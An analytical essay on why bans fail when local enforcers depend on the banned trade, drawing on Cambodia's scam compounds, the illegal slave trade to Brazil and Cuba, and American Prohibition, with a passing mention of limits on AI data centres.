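# Why bans fail when local enforcers profit from the banned activity, from the slave trade to limits on AI

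## How officials come to benefit from what they must ban

A ban is a legal prohibition of an activity. A temporary ban, usually on new permits or construction, is called a moratorium. A legislature or national government usually passes a ban, but local officials, police, prosecutors, regulators and courts enforce it. These local enforcers often have something to lose if the ban works, because the activity may provide their neighbours' wages, fund the town's budget or earn them money personally. Bans on the slave trade and on alcohol have both run into trouble for this reason. The problem also applies to newer proposals, such as limits on building data centres, which house the chips that train and run AI systems, in districts that rely partly on tax revenue from the centres.

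In February 2026, the police chief of Kampot, a Cambodian province on the Vietnamese border, explained to reporters why his men had arrested nobody at an empty casino complex. The complex had housed a scam compound, a guarded site where workers, many of them trafficked, defraud people abroad over the internet. He told Reuters that 6,000 to 7,000 people had walked out, and that he had about 1,000 police officers and 300 military police (*Cambodia says it has closed almost 200 scam centers in fraud crackdown*, 2026).

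Odds of five to one explain why police made no arrests that day, but they explain less about the years before. Cyber Scam Monitor's *Wo Casino / Baima Park* (2025) traces those years. Local police already knew about the compound in 2022, when a man asked them to help get his friend out. One officer said this was not detention, since the friend was paid a salary. In March 2025 the province's environment department inspected the site and ordered it to stop discharging waste water. That July, during a national crackdown on scams, the provincial governor advised the casino to comply with gambling regulations. No public report mentions a raid. The compound emptied in January 2026, as Cambodian authorities arrested the tycoon who, officials say, owned it.

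Neither account shows that the police chief gained anything from the compound. A shortage of men may fully explain his conduct, but it is hard to tell from outside.

The pull on officials is easier to see in Prum, a casino town on the Thai border. *Divided Lands* (Fauveaud and Kemp, 2026) describes Prum and seven other places from field research. A man from a nearby village of 270 families told the researchers that about 70 per cent of the villagers went to work in Prum. He was a security guard there, and his wife cleaned a casino. Landowners around the town had invested in rental housing for the workers. Scams and casinos are an economically embedded activity in Prum, meaning one that supplies a large share of a place's jobs, income or public revenue. Prum is a dependent region, meaning a district, state or country that would lose much of its income or revenue if the activity stopped.

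Whole countries can fit that description. *From Fraud to the Frontlines*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, puts the revenue of Cambodia's scam centres above $12.5 billion a year, roughly half of formal GDP. Asia Sentinel's *Under Pressure, Cambodia Cleans Out Cyberscam Compounds*, which also draws on CSIS, gives figures of up to $19 billion and 60 per cent. Those shares imply formal economies of about $25 billion and $32 billion, so at least one GDP figure is wrong, and the safest conclusion is that the trade is very large.

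People can depend on the trade without having chosen it or doing well out of it. In the coastal province of Koh Kong, land concessions for resorts now house scam compounds. A woman there told Fauveaud and Kemp that eviction had forced her husband to give up fishing, which could bring in $50 by noon. He now works in construction on one of the big developments, and life is harder.

### Four routes to a stake in the trade

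An enforcer can come to benefit through personal gain, through money for the office, through gain for the community or through social ties.

The familiar way for officials to benefit is to take a bribe or a share in the business. According to a 2025 US government report on human trafficking, cited by CSIS, senior Cambodian officials reportedly take part in scam operations and benefit from them. Lower-ranking officials may sell warnings that the police are coming. Amnesty International's *Falling Through the Cracks* (2026), a study of the crackdown based partly on interviews with 73 survivors, records at least four instances in which managers moved captives to avoid the police, probably after a tip-off.

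Money for the office is less well known and in some ways more troublesome, because the official need not keep any of it. In *Informal Fiscal Systems in Developing Countries*, Aman-Rana, Minaudier and Sukhtankar (2023) surveyed the heads of 180 police stations in a large Indian state and compared the cost of petrol for patrols with the petrol money each station received. No station received enough, and the average shortfall was 14,845 rupees a month, about 95 per cent of the estimated cost. They learned that junior officers are "supposed to find other means".

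In their figures from the Pakistani province of Punjab, 82 per cent of 750 local bureaucrats agreed that they provided services such as flood relief and free food without full official funding, and all of those said they personally helped to fill the gap. Among the supervisors, 90 per cent gave corruption as the reason the government sends too little. That bribes cover the difference is an inference, since nobody traced the money, and the research is about public finance rather than bans. But the same reasoning is easy to apply to bans. If a police station buys its petrol with payments from an illegal trade, it can no longer run its cars once the trade is closed.

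A mayor or governor who takes no money from a banned trade may still benefit from it, because the jobs and tax revenue it brings to the community also bring political support. Such an official has in mind people like the villager outside Prum and his wife. The Cambodian government had itself promoted casino towns to raise revenue, targeting gamblers from countries that forbid casinos.

Officials can have social ties to a banned business without taking money from it. In the border town of Bavet, a scam worker told Fauveaud and Kemp that the owners usually had meals with provincial leaders, and that his boss had invited the governor to a party at the casino. This is one anonymous man's account. A constable is more likely to be connected through a cousin who works as a gate guard.

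Bribes, hidden shares and paid tip-offs are crimes almost everywhere, and unofficial levies usually are too, even when the money is spent on petrol. Fees and fines that the law provides for, tax revenue, votes and friendship are lawful. Some arrangements are hard to classify. The early casinos in Prum had profit-sharing deals with provincial authorities, which could have been revenue policy, graft or both.

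A prosecutor can remove a police chief who takes bribes, but the successor inherits the same petrol budget and the same town, and can leave the trade alone without breaking any anti-corruption rule.

### Capture, forbearance or incapacity

Regulatory capture is the usual name for enforcement that serves the regulated interest instead of the rule's purpose. For local bans, the term should cover lawful dependence as well as bribes. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes a narrower definition from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his co-author David Moss, in which regulation is repeatedly turned from the public interest towards the industry's "by the intent and action of the industry itself". That last condition would exclude some local cases, because a casino doesn't have to lobby a governor whose province already depends on its money.

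Broad or narrow, the charge is easy to make and hard to prove. Engstrom (2013) points out that it requires a view of what the public interest is, and a judgement about what the regulator would have done without the industry's influence. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests taking the public interest from statutes that the legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. For a ban this is simple enough, at least on paper, because the statute tells officials to stop the activity. (Whether the ban is wise is another matter.)

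It is hard to know what a regulator would have done had it not been captured, and accusations of capture are little help. *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application* (2022), a study of 41 rules and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration, found that interest groups that had lost a policy fight were more likely than the winners to call the process captured, even when both were given the same definition of capture.

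An idle police station has two other possible explanations. One is forbearance, in which an official who could enforce the law chooses not to, usually to keep voters' support. The other is that the state cannot enforce the ban. It may have too few officers, as the police chief in Kampot claimed, or too little public consent, so that too many people break the law or shield those who do. The explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when conditions change.

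| What changes, with the law and the demand as before | If capture explains the failure | If forbearance explains it | If incapacity or lack of consent explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The enforcer loses a stake in the trade, or someone without a stake takes over | Enforcement rises | Little change, unless the newcomer answers to other voters | Little change |
| Office passes to a politician with different supporters | Little change while the industry's hold on the office lasts | Enforcement follows the new supporters' wishes | Little change |
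| The police get more officers and money | Little change | Little change | Enforcement rises if officers were the shortage, and hardly moves if the public rejects the ban |

The top row describes the test for capture, which is to change the enforcer's stake, or the enforcer, while the law and the demand for the banned thing stay fixed. If enforcement then rises sharply, incapacity was not the obstacle, because the police force and the public are the same as before.

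Unlicensed street vending was illegal in Bogotá throughout the 2000s, and the number of vendors fell only slightly, from about 83,000 in 1996 to 79,000 in 2006. Yet the police carried out almost 3,000 operations against vendors under Antanas Mockus, mayor from 2001 to 2003, and fewer than 100 under his successor, Luis Garzón. The city's tax revenue was growing, so a lack of money doesn't explain the decline in operations well. In *The Distributive Politics of Enforcement*, Holland attributes the drop to the mayors' different voters: Mockus had drawn his support from richer districts and Garzón from poorer ones, and street vendors had marched for Garzón's party.

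So a change of enforcer can rule out incapacity without establishing capture. Establishing capture also requires knowing what the new enforcer stood to gain or lose, and from whom. Even then, capture is hard to identify in a region that depends on the banned activity. If half a mayor's voters work for the casino, sparing it pleases both the voters and the owner. An observer can tell which of them the mayor is serving only if the jobs disappear while the owner's payments continue, or the payments stop while the jobs remain.

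Cambodia's crackdown is a less clear test. According to Cyber Scam Monitor's *KMH Paradise Tower Casino Hotel / KMH 2* (2025), residents reported in 2024 that the KMH casino was hosting foreign online workers, but police inspected it and called the reports untrue. In May 2026 police raided the same building and found evidence of scams. The stakes for officials had changed between the two visits. In July 2025 the prime minister signed an order making failure to act against scams a ground for dismissal. That October the United States imposed sanctions on Prince Holding Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, and indicted its chairman for allegedly directing forced-labour compounds; he denies wrongdoing. Mahtani (2026), in *Cambodia cracked down on scams costing Americans billions*, attributes the crackdown to foreign pressure.

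All this is evidence that incapacity was not the full explanation. It does not show that local police had been paid off, because a frightened government can also push an honest but indifferent force into action. Nor was the threat of dismissal enough everywhere. In Kampot, the casino stayed open for six months while that threat was in place.

The choice of targets is also inconclusive. Amnesty International found evidence of state intervention at only 24 of the 86 compounds it identified, though it accepts that the true number is probably higher. The government claims more than 250 interventions across the country. The worker in Bavet thought that police raided "small scam places with no tycoons to protect them". Such a pattern would be consistent with capture, but also with a weak police force that raids only the targets it can handle.

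### The bans that held

Most of what people know about failed bans comes from famous failures, which are an unrepresentative sample. Historians have little to write about when a ban works, because no smugglers are tried and no sheriffs take bribes.

To learn whether local profit makes bans fail, we have to compare bans that failed with bans that held. Suppose local enforcers profited from the banned activity in nine of ten failed bans. If they also profited in nine of ten bans that held, we have no evidence that profit makes bans fail. If they profited in only two of the ten that held, the evidence may be strong. The most useful cases are bans that held in some places or years and failed in others.

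Moss and Carpenter conclude that compelling evidence no longer supports the older, more extreme accounts of regulatory capture, in which powerful firms inevitably buy their regulators. Capture comes in degrees, and an enforcer with a stake in a trade may still sometimes act against it.

Whether enforcement appears to have worked also depends on when one checks. In 2019 Cambodia banned online gambling, apparently under pressure from Beijing. The ban emptied the seaside town of Sihanoukville, and Asia Sentinel reported that an estimated 450,000 Chinese had left the country by 2020. The compounds were soon back. On Bokor mountain, also in Kampot, police intervened at a scam compound in 2023, and Amnesty International found it abandoned in late 2024. The intervention would have counted as a success then, but by early 2025 the compound was running again.

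## The illegal slave trade to Brazil and Cuba, 1817–1867

Brazil banned the import of enslaved Africans in 1831, but the trade continued and then grew. It collapsed only after a second ban in 1850. The Foreign Office in London counted about 54,000 people landed in 1849, 23,000 in 1850 and a little over 3,000 in 1851. Coffee planters wanted labour as much in 1851 as they had two years earlier, so a fall in demand is unlikely to explain the collapse. In Cuba, then a Spanish colony, the trade was illegal from the early 1820s but lasted into the 1860s. The British navy hunted slave ships bound for Brazil and Cuba throughout this period.

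### The law of 1831 and the men who applied it

Britain outlawed its slave trade in 1807 and spent the next half-century pressing other countries to follow. In 1817 it agreed with Portugal, which then ruled Brazil, that each navy could search the other's merchant ships for captives. Mixed commissions in Rio de Janeiro, Sierra Leone and London judged the ships the navies seized. Each commission had a judge and an arbitrator from each country, and nobody could appeal its decisions. If it condemned a ship, the two governments split the money from the sale. The captives on board became legally free, though they still had to work for whomever the government chose. The owner, captain and crew went home for trial because the commissions had no power over them.

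Brazil became independent in 1822 and needed British recognition, and Britain demanded an end to the slave trade in return. A treaty of 1826 allowed the trade to continue for three more years. The law of 7 November 1831 was stricter than any of the treaties. It declared that all slaves brought into the country from then on were free, and it required the government to send them back to Africa. Anyone who knowingly put money into a voyage, helped with a landing or allowed one on his land counted as an importer and could go to prison.

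People who lived among the coffee estates were responsible for enforcing the ban. Voters in each parish elected the justices of the peace, and local juries tried the accused. *A Capital do Comendador* (Moraes 2009), a study of trials over illegal landings, describes the regulations of April 1832, which required police and justices to inspect every ship entering or leaving port. A justice who heard that someone had bought a newly arrived African was to summon the captive and test whether he understood Portuguese. If he did not, the justice had to find out through an interpreter when the captive had arrived, on which ship and through whose hands.

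Joaquim José de Souza Breves was one of the men who held such posts. He owned more than thirty properties and some 6,000 enslaved people, and may have been the largest coffee planter in Brazil. In the district of São João do Príncipe, he was a councillor, president of the council and, for several terms in the 1850s and 1860s, justice of the peace.

A justice like Breves did not need a bribe to ignore a landing. He might want the captives himself, and if he did not, his voters and relatives did. The historian Martha Abreu, whom Moraes quotes, attributes the failure of the ban to local support for smuggling and to the ready market that coffee provided. Her account fits capture through lawful dependence, forbearance, and a lack of public consent equally well, and no evidence from before 1850 distinguishes between these explanations.

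Brazilians came to call the 1831 law one *para inglês ver*, "for the English to see", and historians long treated it as a sham from the start. More recent historians are less sure. Planters and provincial assemblies lobbied for years to have the law changed or repealed, which suggests that it had some effect. In 1837 its own author, the Marquis of Barbacena, proposed to repeal it. His bill would have protected buyers from prosecution and ended the claim to freedom of Africans already sold, but it would have sent traders before professional judges. When the Liberals revived the bill in 1848, they changed it so that juries would again try the traders.

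Traders landed roughly three-quarters of a million people in Brazil illegally. The authorities freed about 11,000 under the treaties and both laws together.

### A court outside the coffee districts

In June 1850 British warships began entering Brazilian ports to seize and sink slave ships. On 12 July the Brazilian government put a new bill before the Chamber of Deputies, which debated it in secret and passed it in five days. It became law on 4 September and became known as the Eusébio de Queiroz Law, after the justice minister who had steered it through.

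Importing captives now counted as piracy. Trials also moved from the local area to the Auditoria Geral da Marinha, the navy's court. Its judges, called auditors, were professional lawyers chosen by the government. An auditor decided whether a ship was a slaver, whether the traders were guilty, and whether Africans found on board, on the beach or in a nearby storehouse were free. Appeals went to the Council of State, whose members the emperor appointed for life. Police chiefs and municipal judges still had to carry out searches, but they had to bring whatever they found to the auditor in one of six ports. This was recentralised enforcement, in which the power to enforce moves from local bodies to a higher level of government.

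Planters fared better under the law than traders did. A man accused of buying a captive still faced a local jury, as under the 1831 law. The historian José Murilo de Carvalho considered this, in practice, an amnesty that came close to legalising the ownership of everyone smuggled in since 1831.

The government also paid people to enforce the ban. The crew that captured a slave ship shared the proceeds of its sale, less a quarter for the informer if there was one, and received a further 40 mil-réis (40,000 réis) for each African on board. A decree of November 1850 gave the auditor, who acted as judge, 2 per cent of this money and his clerk 3 per cent. For a ship with 457 surviving captives, the bounty came to 18,280 mil-réis, of which the judge could expect about 366 and the clerk about 548. Judges therefore earned more by finding that people were free, so the payments also created a bias,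 in this case against the planters.

### The raid on Marambaia

Breves had bought Marambaia, an island on the coast south-west of Rio, in 1847. On the night of 31 January 1851 the acting police chief of the province, Bernardo Augusto Nascentes de Azambuja, sailed there on a navy steamer with about thirty soldiers. The imperial government had sent him after a report that canoes had carried newly landed Africans to one of Breves's beaches three days earlier.

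Breves, with a cloth tied round his head, complained of a migraine and invited Azambuja to lunch. He said no landing had taken place on his property. Azambuja declined and searched the house while his men searched the island. They soon found 16 Africans at a farm close by. Azambuja sent for Breves to come and see, but Breves had gone. The next morning the soldiers brought 153 more people out of the woods, and that afternoon the steamer left with 199 on board.

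A second search was already beginning. A navy corvette had chased another slave ship until it ran aground on the island, and its captives had scattered. The estate's administrator reported the wreck, and João José de Andrade Pinto, the municipal judge and police delegate for nearby Mangaratiba, picked up 21 people before the troops arrived. The justice minister then put him in charge of a search by more than a hundred men. Some of the captives had already starved in the woods. Andrade Pinto was a local official who enforced the law, but it is unclear whether he would have done so without the wreck and a warship offshore.

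The captives went to the House of Correction in Rio, where the auditor, José Baptista Lisboa, had them baptised and numbered. He appointed a guardian to speak for them in court, and two experts to judge whether they had arrived since 1831. The experts relied mainly on language, as the police had. An African who knew no Portuguese was *boçal*, a new arrival, and one who spoke it was *ladino* and had presumably been in Brazil for years. Lisboa questioned the captives who could talk to him and placed newspaper notices giving anyone with a claim thirty days to come forward.

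The language test was easy to dispute and to cheat. Breves wrote to the *Jornal do Commercio* that the police had carried off 46 slaves he had long held because they spoke poor Portuguese. He argued that field hands learned little of the language, and said that one gardener had been there perhaps forty years without learning a word. He also complained that some of his slaves had stripped to loincloths, hidden among the newcomers and pretended to understand nothing, in the hope of being freed.

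On 20 March Lisboa freed all 457 survivors of the wreck. The 199 from the first raid had been harder. One of them, an interpreter whom the court had baptised Firmino, said that 39 of the others had not come on his ship, and four of the 39 told Lisboa that they had landed some days earlier. Under the rules the navy's court could judge only people seized at or immediately after a landing. So on 17 March Lisboa freed 160 and sent the 39 back to the police chief for a separate inquiry, although they too had almost certainly arrived since 1831. (Moraes puts the total seized at 756, but the two rulings cover only 656 people.)

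Breves tried to recover the 46 people seized in the raid. He lodged his complaint in São João do Príncipe, his home district, where he had influence, rather than in Mangaratiba, where the raid had happened. The police delegate in his home district, one of Breves's own legal representatives, took statements from seven witnesses, who all supported Breves. Breves then appealed to the Council of State with these papers and one of Brazil's most eminent jurists as his advocate.

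On 26 June the council threw out the statements because the delegate had no jurisdiction over the raid and nobody had spoken for the Africans at his hearing. It confirmed the freedom of the 160 and refused to hand over the 39. It also cancelled the bounty Lisboa had awarded for the first raid, since the steamer had captured no ship. Moraes suspects Lisboa had been generous because of his own 2 per cent. Breves tried again to reopen the case but failed in September.

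Under the old system, the delegate's inquiry might well have settled the matter, but now three councillors in Rio could disregard it.

The 1831 law had promised the people the court freed a passage home, but they never got it. Instead, the government assigned them to private employers and public institutions, where they owed fourteen years' work. No one knows what became of the 39.

### Cuba, where the ban never took hold

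In an 1817 treaty with Britain, Spain promised to outlaw the trade by 1821, and a mixed commission sat in Havana as one did in Rio. A second treaty, in 1835, allowed the navies to seize ships fitted out for slaving even if they carried no captives. In Cuba, enforcement depended on the captain-general, the governor sent from Madrid, and on the port and district officials under him.

Cuba's captains-general came from outside the island and were not elected by its planters, but contemporaries accused one after another of taking a set payment for each captive landed, with smaller sums going to lower officials. Few receipts exist for such payments, but the traders' own accounts show how much money was available for them.

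Sanjuan-Marroquin and Rodrigo-Alharilla (2023), in *No commercial activity leaves greater benefit*, reconstructed the accounts of 17 voyages that merchants organised from Havana between 1815 and 1830. Traders usually destroyed such records, but these survived in shareholders' letters and in lawsuits, including one between a shipowner and his captain over how to share the profits. Investors put in about 68,000 pesos per voyage on average (a peso was worth a US dollar) and had their money back in six to nine months. Two voyages lost money, one of them half the investment, and the other 15 earned an average return of 100 per cent. The average for all 17 was 84 per cent, compared with around 10 per cent for British and French slaving voyages in the eighteenth century.

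Sanjuan-Marroquin and Rodrigo-Alharilla argue that illegality raised profits by keeping out investors who lacked the right friends and relations. Their voyage accounts give only weak support for this. Just seven of the voyages date from 1821 or later, and those returned 72 per cent on average, against 125 per cent for the eight successful voyages before them. Reports from later decades, however, suggest that margins widened. In 1852 the British judge on the Havana commission wrote that captives who had cost 13 pesos each in Africa were selling for 475 in Cuba.

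The 15 profitable voyages made about 148 pesos for every captive sold. If officials had taken ten pesos per captive, a figure chosen only for illustration, the owners of a ship with 318 captives, the average for 1821 to 1840, would have paid 3,180 pesos and kept more than nine-tenths of their profit. None of the 17 accounts lists bribes separately, though bribes may be hidden under other costs. Antonio Barras y Prado, who worked for a slave-trading house in Havana in the 1850s, saw the books of a voyage that had made nearly 450,000 pesos. The shipowner shared out 75,000 and recorded the remaining 375,000 as expenses. Officials may have received some of that sum, or the owner may simply have robbed his partners, who could not take him to court.

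The chance of losing a ship was small. In 1822 the authorities captured 26 per cent of the expeditions, but the rate soon fell. For 1819 to 1845, Sanjuan-Marroquin and Rodrigo-Alharilla give a risk of 7.65 per cent, although the figures they cite, 69 captures in 1,028 voyages, give 6.7. Using estimates from the slaveholder Domingo del Monte, they conclude that an owner who sent out five ships would profit if two got through. The accounts support this conclusion. If a successful voyage earned 72 per cent and a captured one lost everything, investors would have lost money overall only if more than about 42 per cent of voyages were captured.

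Legal businesses also depended on the trade. Sugar estates worked people to death so quickly that they had to keep buying more; estimates of how long a captive survived on a plantation go up to seven or eight years. Between 1821 and 1845, sales of newly landed Africans were worth 46 per cent as much as Cuba's exports to the United States and 55 per cent as much as the colonial government's budget. A captain-general who enforced the ban would have been closing a business of that size, which the sugar crop depended on.

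Spanish law helped officials ignore the trade. In 1845, ten years after the second treaty, Spain passed a penal law that set punishments for traders but also barred officials from entering plantations to ask where the people working there had come from. A planter was therefore safe once his new captives were on his plantation.

In 1854 the captain-general, Juan de la Pezuela, tried to close that gap. He ordered a register of enslaved people and allowed officials to search the estates for recent arrivals. This is close to the test for capture, because the man in charge now wanted to enforce the ban. But the planters were furious, and Madrid recalled him within the year, before the test was complete. Even without bribes, Spain had reason to prefer a governor who angered the planters less, because it feared losing the island, where some of them favoured joining the slaveholding United States.

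Pezuela's recall shows that an enforcer sent from the centre to replace a local one can act only as long as the government behind him is willing to accept the consequences. In 1861 the British consul in Havana estimated that newly landed captives would sell for about 1,200 pesos each, and that investors in a voyage could make nearly eight times their money.

### The case for British force

A simpler explanation for Brazil's success is that the Royal Navy made the old policy impossible. In the 1850s, diplomats in London and Rio argued over who deserved the credit, and historians still disagree.

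The order of events in 1850 strongly supports crediting the British. Brazil had tolerated the trade for almost twenty years, yet its government produced a new bill within weeks of the first British attacks in its harbours. The British minister in Rio, James Hudson, and the admiral in command agreed to suspend the attacks so that the bill could pass more easily. British influence continued after the vote. On 31 December 1850 Hudson published a note naming Breves's estates on Marambaia as regular landing places and demanding action. Azambuja sailed exactly a month later, and Breves himself said that the note had prompted the searches. British secret funds also paid one informer from Rio's slave-trading community more than £5,000 in 1850 and 1851.

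But Britain had long used force without this result. The Aberdeen Act of 1845 allowed British courts to try Brazilian slave ships as pirates wherever the navy caught them. Over the next four years, around 50,000 to 60,000 captives a year were landed in Brazil, among the highest numbers on record. Patrols missed most ships. Of 6,214 transatlantic slaving voyages between 1808 and 1866 whose outcome is known, 81 per cent reached their destination and 17 per cent ended in capture, according to the database that Sanjuan-Marroquin and Rodrigo-Alharilla used. Cruisers also could do nothing about captives already ashore. Finding the people on Marambaia took soldiers on foot, local fishermen as guides and a police chief with the authority to search a rich man's house.

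The Brazilian government made its own efforts to end the trade. By 1851 it had 13 of its 59 naval vessels working against it, and it deported traders. Others left before they could be deported. The British consul in Lisbon estimated that 300 to 400 people connected with the trade moved from Brazil to Portugal in the year to March 1851, taking about £400,000 with them. Some capital from the trade stayed in Brazil and went into railways, coffee and banking. In his report for 1853, the foreign minister, Antonio Paulino Limpo de Abreu, who had been one of the three councillors in the Marambaia appeal, told the legislature that there had been no slave landings since December 1852.

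The two explanations conflict less than they seem to, because they answer different questions. British force better explains why the government in Rio changed its mind in the summer of 1850. (Ministers also feared a slave revolt like Haiti's, but they had feared that for years.) British force doesn't explain well how that decision was enforced on planters' beaches. Brazil did little to enforce its 1831 law, and when Britain began using harsher force in 1845, it got little help from Brazilian police. The trade flourished in both periods and ended when Brazil enforced its ban under British pressure. The new court never worked without a British threat in the background, so nobody can say whether it would have been enough alone.

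### Why the new court worked when the old ones had not

Lack of capacity is unlikely to be the main reason Brazil had failed to stop the trade earlier. The navy already had 35 ships in July 1850, and the state that searched Marambaia in 1851 was much the same as the one that had left such places alone in 1849. But different people now gave the orders and judged the resulting cases, and they stood to gain different things. Local jurors had to live alongside the planter after the trial, whereas Lisboa did not, and his fees rose with the number of Africans he freed.

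The ban on imports also held partly because the government asked less of the planters than the 1831 law had, and left earlier violations unpunished. Hundreds of thousands of people then working on the estates were legally free because they had arrived after November 1831. Azambuja assured Breves in print that he had gone to Marambaia only to look for people who had just landed, not to "resolve the past". A planter could therefore accept the end of the trade and keep everyone he had already bought. If the auditors had tried to free everyone held illegally, they would have met resistance that no court in Rio was likely to overcome.

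The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from a landing in December 1852. An American ship landed about 500 Africans at Bracuí, further along the same coast, on land owned by Breves's elder brother José. The police delegate of Angra dos Reis reported the landing, and the government sent troops from Rio to search the coffee estates inland. They recovered 68 people. This case never went to the navy's court, for reasons Moraes could not establish. A jury in Angra dos Reis acquitted Joaquim Breves of importing Africans. Another planter, Manoel de Aguiar Vallim, was also acquitted.

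The naval auditor's ruling freed the Africans at Marambaia but did not decide whether Breves was guilty, so it can't be compared directly with the jury's acquittal of the planters in the Bracuí case. The 68 people from Bracuí were also freed, by the justice minister. The acquittal does show that planters had little to fear from a local jury even in 1853, when the government was serious about enforcing the ban and the trade had nearly ended.

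The case also shows that moving power to the capital can let friendships there influence enforcement. José Breves owned the land where the ship had put in, yet he was not charged. He was a Conservative, as was the government, and he wrote to Eusébio de Queiroz to complain about the searches. Moraes thinks their friendship probably protected him. Joaquim, whose island the government had raided two years before, was a Liberal.

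In June 1854 the government extended the auditors' power to try cases to cover everyone suspected of an interest in the trade, so that local juries would no longer try them. By then hardly any landings were left to prosecute.

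## Alcohol and gambling in the United States, 1920–1957

Brazil suppressed its slave trade after bypassing local officials and moving trials from the coffee districts to judges chosen in the capital. The United States relied mostly on local officials and juries to enforce Prohibition, its ban on alcohol, which began in January 1920 and lasted nearly fourteen years. Many of these elected sheriffs, city police and jurors served in places where people wanted to keep drinking.

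Prohibition rested on the Eighteenth Amendment, which banned making, selling, transporting, importing or exporting intoxicating liquor as a drink. Buying and drinking it remained legal under federal law. Congress set out the details in the National Prohibition Act of October 1919, usually called the Volstead Act, which counted anything with half a per cent of alcohol or more as intoxicating, including ordinary beer. A first conviction for selling could bring a fine of up to $1,000 or six months in prison.

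### Two governments with the same job

Before the Eighteenth Amendment, the states decided who could make or sell alcohol within their borders, and the federal government had no general police force. The amendment's second section gave Congress and the states "concurrent power to enforce this article by appropriate legislation". The federal and state governments could each pass liquor laws and prosecute the same bootlegger, but the clause did not require either to act. It therefore allowed each to leave enforcement to the other, although people supposed that one would step in wherever the other failed.

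In 1929 President Herbert Hoover set up the National Commission on Law Observance and Enforcement to find out what had gone wrong. It was known as the Wickersham Commission, after its chairman, a former attorney general. According to its *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931), 33 of the 48 states had their own prohibition laws when the amendment was adopted, and 12 of the other 15 passed them afterwards.

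Some states then repealed their own prohibition laws. New York's legislature did so on 31 May 1923. Bootleggers there were still breaking federal law, but state prosecutors no longer had a state liquor law to charge them under. Nevada repealed its statute the same year and passed another, but the state's supreme court struck down the new one because of a fault in its title, and the state did not replace it. Montana repealed its law in 1926, Wisconsin in 1929 and Massachusetts, by referendum, in 1930.

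Even states that had been dry for years began to leave enforcement to Washington. The Wickersham Commission found officials who considered it "a federal concern", sometimes in places where most residents supported the ban.

Kansas was one of the states that kept trying to enforce Prohibition. It had been dry for over fifty years, its law went further than the federal one, and in 1929 it set aside money for special prosecutors. A federal survey in March 1930 rated enforcement as fairly normal in 101 of its 105 counties, but bad or, at best, fair in the counties with the main cities, and bad in the mining areas. The same law applied in every county, so it does not explain the difference. Local opinion probably explains much of it, although cities are also harder to police than farming counties.

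### The federal agents

Federal agents were too few to replace the local police. According to the Wickersham Commission, the enforcement branch of the federal Prohibition service grew from 1,512 people in 1920 to 2,836 in 1930, about one for every 42,000 Americans. In the spring of 1926, the official in charge told a Senate committee that he had 280 men to patrol the land borders with both Canada and Mexico.

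These agents were also badly paid. In July 1920 most earned between $1,200 and $2,000 a year, and turnover in the enforcement branch averaged 40 per cent a year over the decade. Between 1920 and June 1930 the service made 17,972 appointments and dismissed 1,604 people for bribery, extortion, theft and similar offences, or about one dismissal for every 11 appointments. The dismissal figure includes only those whom the service caught.

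Cases that the states declined to bring ended up in federal courts, which were used to handling fewer and larger ones. Federal liquor prosecutions grew sevenfold in the first five years of Prohibition. To clear the backlog, prosecutors in several cities offered light penalties in return for guilty pleas. In the year to June 1930, 41 per cent of convictions across all federal courts led to some form of imprisonment, compared with 4 to 6 per cent in three crowded urban districts. A large bootlegging business could treat its employees' fines as an ordinary running cost.

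A reform in 1927 allows a rough check on how far dishonest federal agents were to blame. Until then, politicians had handed out the jobs as patronage. Congress now required agents to qualify through the civil service, and 59 per cent of the existing staff who took the examination failed it. Dismissals for misconduct fell from 197 in 1928 to 85 in 1930, although the service had grown. About half of its staff in April 1930 had joined since the start of 1928.

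The Wickersham Commission found good whisky for sale almost everywhere, at prices that people of means could easily afford. If corrupt federal agents had been the main obstacle to enforcement, liquor should have become scarce or expensive as they left. The commission's finding therefore suggests that replacing federal agents made little difference while there were so few of them and local police stayed the same. It doesn't show what effect replacing the local police would have had.

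### Who paid the police

Liquor money had influenced the police before Prohibition. Brewers and wholesalers owned or controlled most saloons, and many saloon-keepers were local political leaders who could deliver a block of votes. They used their influence to protect saloons that broke the licensing laws. Public anger at this was one reason the amendment passed, but enforcing the ban depended on many of the same police forces.

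The illegal trade had more money to spend on protection than the saloons ever had, and nobody in it could operate openly without protection. The Wickersham Commission cited court cases involving "the police, prosecuting and administrative organizations of whole communities", and evidence that politicians collected regular payments from the trade. Investigators had recently uncovered three conspiracies, which led to the indictment of 219, 156 and 102 people. Such conspiracies involved illegal producers and distributors, local politicians and policemen.

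This evidence establishes that police corruption was common, but not how common. The commission could not compel testimony and did not estimate how many officers took money. Court cases reveal corruption only where another official was willing to prosecute it.

Lawful businesses profited too. Corn sugar had few legitimate uses, but it was ideal for distilling whisky because it left no smell or ash. Its output grew sixfold between 1919 and 1929. Grape growers also expanded far beyond normal demand. The commission observed that this gave many influential and otherwise law-abiding people a financial interest in weak enforcement. A sheriff in a grape-growing county could take that interest into account when seeking election, even if he had no contact with bootleggers.

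### Voters who learned what enforcement cost

Prohibition enforcement might have failed even without corruption, because many voters did not want it to succeed. *The Political Economy of Moral Conflict* (García-Jimeno, 2016) develops this argument into a statistical model of American cities. In the model, residents choose how strictly their city enforces Prohibition, see what happens to crime, and then choose again.

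People in the model differ in their moral views about alcohol, which change slowly if at all, and in their beliefs about whether enforcing the ban will increase crime, which can change quickly. A Baptist who thinks drinking is sinful and expects the ban to be peaceful will want strict enforcement. If murders then rise, he may still think drinking is sinful but want the police to leave the bars alone.

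The model assumes that strict enforcement can cause violence. Illegal sellers cannot take their disputes to court, raids tend to drive out the more timid sellers, and police who chase bootleggers have less time for other crime. Residents do not know how large this effect is, so each year they revise their estimate based on the homicide rate, which also changes for other reasons. Residents of a city that barely enforces the ban therefore learn little about how much violence strict enforcement would cause.

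According to the 2011 draft of his paper, García-Jimeno took homicide figures from national mortality statistics and police budgets from census reports on city finances. He used arrests for drunkenness to measure the alcohol market. He estimated moral views from each city's religious make-up, since Baptists and Methodists generally favoured the ban while Catholics, Lutherans and Jews generally did not, and used referendums on alcohol to track changes in opinion. The main estimates use 66 cities with complete records from 1911 to 1936.

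In the fitted model, Prohibition enforcement raised the homicide rate by 15 per cent. As residents learned of this effect, cities relaxed their policing, and the alcohol market recovered to 60 per cent of its size before the ban. Between the 1910s and the later referendums, the share voting against prohibition rose by about 30 percentage points in the north-east, 20 in the Midwest and West, and 10 in the South.

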